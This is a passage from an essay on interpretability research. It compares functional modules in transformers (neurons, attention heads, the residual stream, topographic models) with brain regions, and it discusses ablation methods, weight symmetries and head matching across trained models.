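The main ablation has a weakness that particularly affects the language result. The researchers gave the neurons the values they would have had on the altered problem, rather than setting them to zero. "86 + 15" and "86 + 16" have the same grammar, so a neuron that handles grammar should have nearly the same value on both. Swapping the two values would do little harm even if the model needed that neuron to read the problem.

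Han and colleagues largely answered the objection by repeating the experiment in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with zeros and with average values. Setting the language neurons to zero lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on other language tasks and by only 0.7 on tasks from other domains. The pattern held, but the effects were smaller than in the main experiment. For formal reasoning, the drop within the domain shrank from 32.9 points to 6.2. Much of the damage in the main experiment therefore came from giving the model misleading information, not just from losing the neurons.

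In a test of free writing, the researchers zeroed a larger group of language neurons and asked the model about a rubber band left in a hot car. The model made grammatical mistakes but reasoned correctly about the physics. When they removed the physical-reasoning neurons instead, it wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong. This is only one example, but it is much closer to the evidence from patients than the gibberish in the earlier study.

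### Shared wording and shared neurons

Tasks in the same domain also have similar wording, such as the mentions of people in social tasks and objects in physical ones. They could therefore share neurons because of their wording rather than the reasoning they require. To test this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using four measures. The measure based on the meaning of whole sentences matched the four domains best, but its agreement score was only 0.39. After the researchers allowed for similar wording, tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons than tasks from different domains.

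They also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which did well on the language tasks but much worse than chance on the others. In this model, the analysis separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. This suggests that the groups depend on the model being able to do the tasks. But GPT-2 small is hundreds of times smaller than the other models, so it may also represent the meaning of the prompts less well.

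Some of the overlap may come from the format of the prompts. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples followed by a new case. The researchers scored neurons at the last position before the answer, where a shared format could easily affect the scores. Testing the same physical problems in several formats would show how much it does.

### Modules and the architecture

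Layer boundaries do not separate the four groups, because neurons for all four domains were most common in the same middle-to-late layers. Within those layers, each domain used largely different neurons. Only the language neurons were also common in early layers. Treating a middle-to-late MLP block as a unit would mix all four domains, a mistake much like treating Brodmann area 4 as a single motor region.

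The results are less informative about the boundaries of neurons and heads. The method could select only whole neurons, so it could not have found a module made of directions spanning multiple neurons. It also left out attention heads, which may have modules of their own.

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, took attention heads as their units and found that some were specialised. They trained simple classifiers to tell from a head's output which of eight functions a question required, such as recognising objects or doing mathematics. In one model, the classifiers reached an accuracy above 90% for fewer than 7% of the heads. Masking the 10% of heads best for a function usually did far more harm than masking random heads, and masking heads for an unrelated function did less harm. Some heads served several functions.

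Researchers can therefore find specialised groups of either heads or neurons, and finding one kind does not rule out the other. A better test would identify a group of each kind for the same function in the same model, and see which better predicts what the model can still do after an ablation.

### Heads that resemble brain activity

Researchers can also compare individual heads with brain activity. In scans of 63 people listening to stories, the 144 heads of BERT fell along gradients according to which parts of the brain's language network they helped predict. A head's position depended partly on its layer and on how far back in the text it usually attended. Two patterns accounted for 92% of the variation, but only 17% after the researchers shuffled the output dimensions among the heads in each layer. This is good evidence that the dimensions within a head belong together more than random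 ones do, but not that each head has a single function.

An attention head that resembles the brain may still do little for the model. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) used a puzzle in which people and models complete a pattern, such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. They recorded EEG over the front of people's heads and measured how much the brain's response differed between each pair of eight patterns. They then made the same comparisons using the output of every attention head in 17 models. They counted an attention head as brain-like if patterns that produced similar responses in people also produced similar outputs in that head.

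They separately estimated how much each head contributed to the right answer. The two scores were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.017. Removing brain-like heads usually lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, by up to 12.8 percentage points. But removing the heads that contributed most lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 points more than removing random ones, and that maximum was reached after removing about half as many heads.

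Some of the brain-like heads attended to the symbol that appeared only once in a pattern. People also tended to look there. Removing such heads did less harm on average than removing random heads. In most of the patterns, that symbol was also the answer, so a head can attend to the right place without the model relying on what the head copies from there.

These findings do not contradict the results for language-selective units, because the studies chose units differently and tested different tasks. The brain measure was also narrow, using only 28 pairs of patterns and one kind of EEG signal, and other heads may have compensated for the missing ones. But the results are a good reason not to treat similarity to the brain as evidence that a unit matters.

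### What would make a selected set real

A localizer relies on the two conditions differing mainly in the function of interest. Sentences differ from non-words in grammar, meaning and word familiarity, so a unit could pass the test for any of these reasons. Researchers who keep the top 1% of units will also get a result from any contrast, even one between two arbitrary collections of text.

A set of units is more convincing if different contrasts for the same function select it, because they could have selected unrelated sets. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applied a localizer to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and found that different kinds of grammatical agreement share units. The main results also held when the researchers kept 0.5% or 5% of the units instead of 1%.

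Another test is a double dissociation, in which removing one set of units mainly harms one ability and removing a second set mainly harms another. This helps rule out the possibility that one task is easier to disrupt. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) applied the test to Chinese-selective and English-selective neurons in 17 models. Removing the Chinese-selective neurons harmed Chinese more than English in every model, but removing the English-selective neurons reliably harmed English more in only five. The way the researchers measured a neuron's importance also affected which language they could localise and how cleanly.

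A real part might also have a natural edge, where units inside the set differ clearly from those outside, but Han and colleagues' modules do not seem to have one. When they kept only the top 0.05% of neurons for each task, overlap was 5.4 times as high within domains as across them. The ratio fell to 4.3 at 0.1%, 2.1 at 1% and 1.4 at 5%. Some of that decline is inevitable as the sets grow, but the figures give no reason to choose one cutoff over another. In a brain, a neuroscientist can at least check whether the selected places lie together. Neurons in an ordinary MLP block have no meaningful positions, although *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) ran similar localizers on a model trained with a spatial layout and found distinct clusters.

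## How a designed boundary differs from a discovered one

Brodmann was wrong about some borders around the visual cortex, where researchers have since replaced his area 19 with several smaller areas. Nobody can make this mistake about an attention head, because engineers choose its width before training and anyone can read its border from the code. A neuroscientist has to establish both that a border exists and that it matters, while an interpretability researcher studying a head only has to find out whether its border matters.

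A designed border is easier to find than a discovered one but less informative. When several independent measures change together at the edge of V1, their agreement is evidence about the cortex, because they might not have changed together. An attention head's border is just as sharp in an untrained network, so its sharpness is not evidence about what training has put on either side.

### Changes that leave the output alone

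Some changes to a network's weights, called symmetries, leave its output the same for every input. They offer a way to judge a designed boundary without studying a particular model. If an engineer can mix two parts freely and undo the mixing later, the boundary between them is only a matter of notation. Otherwise, it limits what the network can compute.

| Part | Changes that keep the output | Changes that usually alter it |
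|---|---|---|
| Heads in one layer | Reordering whole heads | Mixing values between heads |
| Value space inside a head | Any invertible change, if W_O undoes it | A change that W_O does not undo |
| Neurons in an MLP block | Reordering | Rotating |
| Residual stream | Reordering or rotating it throughout the model | Rotating it in one layer only |
| Transformer layers | None in general | Reordering, though sometimes only slightly |

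Reordering heads is harmless because an attention layer adds their outputs, and, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes, the change only reorders the sum. Inside a head, the matrices W_V and W_O affect the output only through their product. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) gives the algebra for any invertible matrix S:

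(W_O S)(S⁻¹ W_V) = W_O W_V

Queries and keys have a similar freedom, although some ways of encoding position restrict it.

For example, suppose a head of width 2 copies two numbers from each token: n, for how name-like it is, and p, for how plural it is. The head writes n along a direction a in the residual stream and p along a direction b, so its output is na + pb. An engineer could make the head carry n + p and n − p instead, and write them along (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2. The output would be

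(n + p)(a + b)/2 + (n − p)(a − b)/2 = na + pb

which is the same as before. Neither working dimension now stands for names or plurals, and no test of the model's behaviour could detect the change.

Now suppose that two heads of width 1 share the job. Head 1 carries n and attends only to "Mary", where n is 3 and p is 1. Head 2 carries p and attends only to "cats", where n is 1 and p is 3. Together they write 3a + 3b. If the engineer mixes the values as before, head 1 carries n + p from "Mary", which is 4, and head 2 carries n − p from "cats", which is −2. The output becomes

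4(a + b)/2 − 2(a − b)/2 = a + 3b

The mixing fails because each head has its own softmax, and the two heads can therefore take their values from different words. If both heads had attended to "Mary", the output would have been 3a + b with or without the mixing.

The border between two attention heads matters only to the extent that their attention patterns differ. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, several heads attend to the previous token. The more their patterns match, the more freely training could divide the copied information among them without changing the result. That may be partly why the heads' shares of the residual stream overlapped about as much as random shares would.

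For attention in general, the border between heads is real. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) derives the largest group of symmetries for a layer of heads, which contains reorderings of the heads and invertible changes inside each one, but nothing that mixes them. In *Interfaces and Modules*, Kozyra and Bronstein (2026) checked a small case, two heads of width four with random weights, by trying all 40,320 ways of reordering the eight working dimensions. Only 1,152 left the output unchanged, and these were exactly the ones that kept each head's four dimensions together.

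Neurons have a different kind of boundary, because the nonlinearity applies to each one separately. Suppose two neurons receive 1 and −1, and each sets negative values to zero, which gives 1 and 0. If an engineer first rotates the pair of inputs by 45 degrees, they become about 1.41 and 0. Neither is negative, so the neurons leave them unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0.

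The residual stream is much less constrained. Many recent models rescale the stream before each part reads it, dividing the vector by its overall size and multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain. An engineer can fold the gains into the weights that read the result, so that the remaining rescaling depends only on the vector's length, which rotation doesn't change. The engineer can then rotate the embeddings and everything the parts write to the stream, and reverse the rotation wherever a part or the final output step reads from it. Every head and neuron receives the same input as before. Older models such as GPT-2 also subtract the average of the coordinates, so they need one more adjustment to the weights. Reordering the coordinates works even without folding, and *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) traces such a reordering from the embedding to the final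 output.

The freedom to rotate the stream is a problem for the language localizer that AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed from neuroscience, which treats each coordinate of the stream as a unit. If two models differed only by a rotation of the stream, they would give identical answers to every question, but the localizer would select different "language-selective units" in each. A trained model's coordinates may still be unusual, as the outliers with very large activity show, but they are a property of that particular set of weights, and the model's behaviour doesn't depend on them.

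Kozyra and Bronstein's software uses a model's code to work out which coordinates must move together. In GPT-2 small it finds 301 separate spaces: one for the residual stream, two for each of the 144 heads, and one for each of the 12 MLP blocks. The residual stream counts as one space because every layer adds to the same coordinates, so the map has no borders between layers there. Brodmann had the tissue but no design to work from, whereas the software uses the design and ignores the values of the weights, so it would find the same 301 spaces in an untrained model.

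### Matching heads between trained models

V1 is in the same part of the brain in every normal person. *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) notes that some of its fine structure recurs too. In humans and other primates, V1 contains "pinwheels", where neurons' preferred orientation rotates smoothly around a central point.

Head 5 of a layer in one model doesn't correspond to head 5 of that layer in another, even if the models share the same design and training data. The heads in a layer initially differ only in their random weights, so which head takes on a given function is largely accidental. A claim about "head 9.6" in GPT-2 small is therefore about one trained copy of that model.

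A function can still recur without a fixed position. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia model, each trained from nine random starts. The heads appeared at nearly the same time in every run, about 1,000 steps (2 billion tokens) into training. Their position varied more, and in the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the run. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the predictions.

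*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared all kinds of heads across copies of the same model. The researchers trained 26 model designs, most of them 50 times from different random starts. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of each other copy, then averaged the similarities. In one eight-layer design, the average was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. When the researchers allowed matches from any layer, most heads still matched one at a similar depth.

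Scores are lowest in the middle layers partly because the heads there are more distinctive. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble the other heads in their own layer, so almost any candidate there will match fairly well. The method also allows several heads to match the same one, and it doesn't compare what the heads copy. The results show that many attention patterns recur, but a high score doesn't prove that two heads are counterparts.

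Switching to an optimiser that handles weight decay differently also made heads in the deeper models much more consistent, with almost no change in how well the models predicted text. The residual stream was more consistent than the heads under either optimiser. That comparison is not quite even, because the measure for the stream is unaffected by rotations, while the measure for heads compares attention patterns directly.

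Different people's brains also match less well outside primary cortex. Area 55b is split in two in some people, and the chains of patches vary from person to person. But a neuroscientist looking for area 55b in a new brain knows roughly where to start. An interpretability researcher looking for a previous-token head in a new model can use depth to narrow the search somewhat, but the head's number doesn't help.

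Matching whole patterns of activity may be better than matching individual parts. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) describes each input by its angles to a shared set of reference examples. Suppose two networks represent "cat" with different numbers. If the angle between "cat" and "dog" is similar in both, and the same is true of many other pairs, the networks share a structure that isn't visible in their coordinates. Rotating a network's activity leaves these angles unchanged. Maiorca reports that researchers can use them to connect parts of separately trained networks without further training, and that brain scans from different people can be aligned in a similar way. This matching doesn't depend on borders in either system.

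### Adding distance to a transformer

Within a layer of a standard transformer, no unit is closer to one unit than to another. The neurons in an MLP block can be reordered without changing its output, because each one connects to the whole residual stream. In the brain, long connections take up space and use energy. *TopoNets* (2025) cites theoretical work that treats short wiring as one of the main evolutionary pressures on the brain. If cells that work together benefit from lying close together, a cell's place on the cortex can indicate its function.

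*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2024) adds distances between the dimensions that determine attention by arranging them on a square grid. It matches each key dimension with a local pool of query dimensions, instead of the usual single one. It also replaces W_O with a matrix that connects only nearby units. Most invertible changes to the value space would break this pattern of local connections, so the engineer can no longer re-express that space freely.

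Binhuraib and colleagues gave each layer only one attention head, because separate heads would have had no spatial relation to one another. They therefore had to remove the boundaries between heads to get a spatial layout.

They trained a 16-layer version on ordinary text and tested which units preferred one kind of sentence to another. Preferences for living or non-living things, concrete or abstract meanings, and visual or movement-related meanings formed smooth maps across the grid. Maps for grammar were much weaker, which was likely because those sentences differed by only one word. The maps did not amount to separate regions, as activity across the grid was nearly the same for both kinds of sentence, with small local differences. This looks more like the gradients in the cortex than like Brodmann's areas. The layout also lowered performance, with an average score of 75.3 on a set of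 language tests, compared with 76.9 for an ordinary single-head model and 78.1 for one with several heads.

Rathi and colleagues kept 16 heads per layer and instead changed what the model was trained to do. They gave every unit in a layer's output a place on a 28-by-28 grid and added a penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = ½ × (1 − correlation between similarity and closeness)

Similarity is how closely two units' activity rises and falls together, and closeness is the inverse of the distance between them. The penalty is lowest when neighbouring units behave alike. The model developed some clusters that responded to language and others that responded more strongly to nouns or verbs. The noun and verb clusters were only moderately distinct, but they became strongly distinct when the researchers blurred the activity to imitate a brain scan. Real scans may also make regions of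 cortex look more distinct than they are.

The large model in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* allows a more direct comparison. The researchers placed the units of all its layers on one continuous sheet and fine-tuned it with a similar penalty, and regions for faces, scenes, speech and language emerged. When they suppressed the 10% of vision units most selective for faces, the model could hardly identify faces but still recognised most bodies, scenes and objects.

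They also trained a twin without the spatial penalty. Its selective units responded like human brain regions to a similar degree, and it scored 43.7% on a test combining images, sound and text, compared with 43.8% for the model with a layout. A network can therefore have selective units without having regions. The researchers rewarded neighbouring units for behaving alike, so some clustering was expected. The more interesting result is that the clusters corresponded to categories such as faces and verbs, since the spatial penalty wasn't defined in terms of categories. But this doesn't show that the same pressure produced the regions in the brain.

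A layout does not necessarily make single units easier to interpret. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) trained image-recognition transformers with and without a spatial penalty. For each image category, they measured how much changing the 16 most active units affected the output. With the strongest penalty, the effect was 2.79 times that of changing random units, compared with 1.68 times without a penalty. Individual neurons were no more selective for one category with the penalty than without it. The most active units were only about 6% closer together on the grid, so the evidence that they form compact regions is weak.

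### Features that have no place

Patches and gradients differ from Brodmann's areas but can still be drawn on a map of the cortex. A feature in superposition differs more, because it is a direction in a network's activity. It may be present only at some token positions and over some range of layers, but it can't be assigned to particular units within a layer.

Deleting units one at a time is a poor way to find a feature's direction. If the direction is spread evenly over the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small's residual stream, deleting one coordinate removes only 1/768 of its squared length, and the same fraction of every other feature spread that way. Rotating the stream would change the feature's value on every coordinate but not the angles between features. A researcher can remove a feature by removing its direction, but has to know the direction first, whereas a surgeon can damage a patch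 of cortex knowing only its position.

A neuroscientist might reply that brains do this too. In population coding, a group of neurons jointly represents something that no single neuron represents. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, write that studying individual neurons is often not enough to understand how the brain computes, and list mixed selectivity and polysemanticity as an issue both fields share.

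This is a strong objection to a simple contrast between a brain made of places and a network made of directions. But a population of neurons still occupies some tissue, even if other populations share it. Its neurons respond nonlinearly, so nobody could rotate their activity and expect the rest of the brain to work as before. The population's closest counterpart in a transformer is probably the row of neurons in an MLP block. The residual stream, which an engineer can rotate freely, has no obvious counterpart in the cortex.

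He and colleagues recommend borrowing a way of organising research from neuroscience, rather than a map. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes, what procedure it follows, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. A cash register, for example, adds numbers, and it could do so in decimal or binary, with gears or a chip. Which heads or layers take part in a behaviour is a question at the third level, where He and colleagues think much interpretability research has concentrated. Rotating the residual stream changes the weights at that level without changing what the model computes.

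They also cite the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped all of its neurons and their connections, but the map alone was not enough to explain how its nervous system produces its behaviour. Anyone with access to a transformer's code and weights starts with an equally complete diagram, including the exact borders of every head and layer, but that diagram alone is not enough to explain the model's behaviour either.
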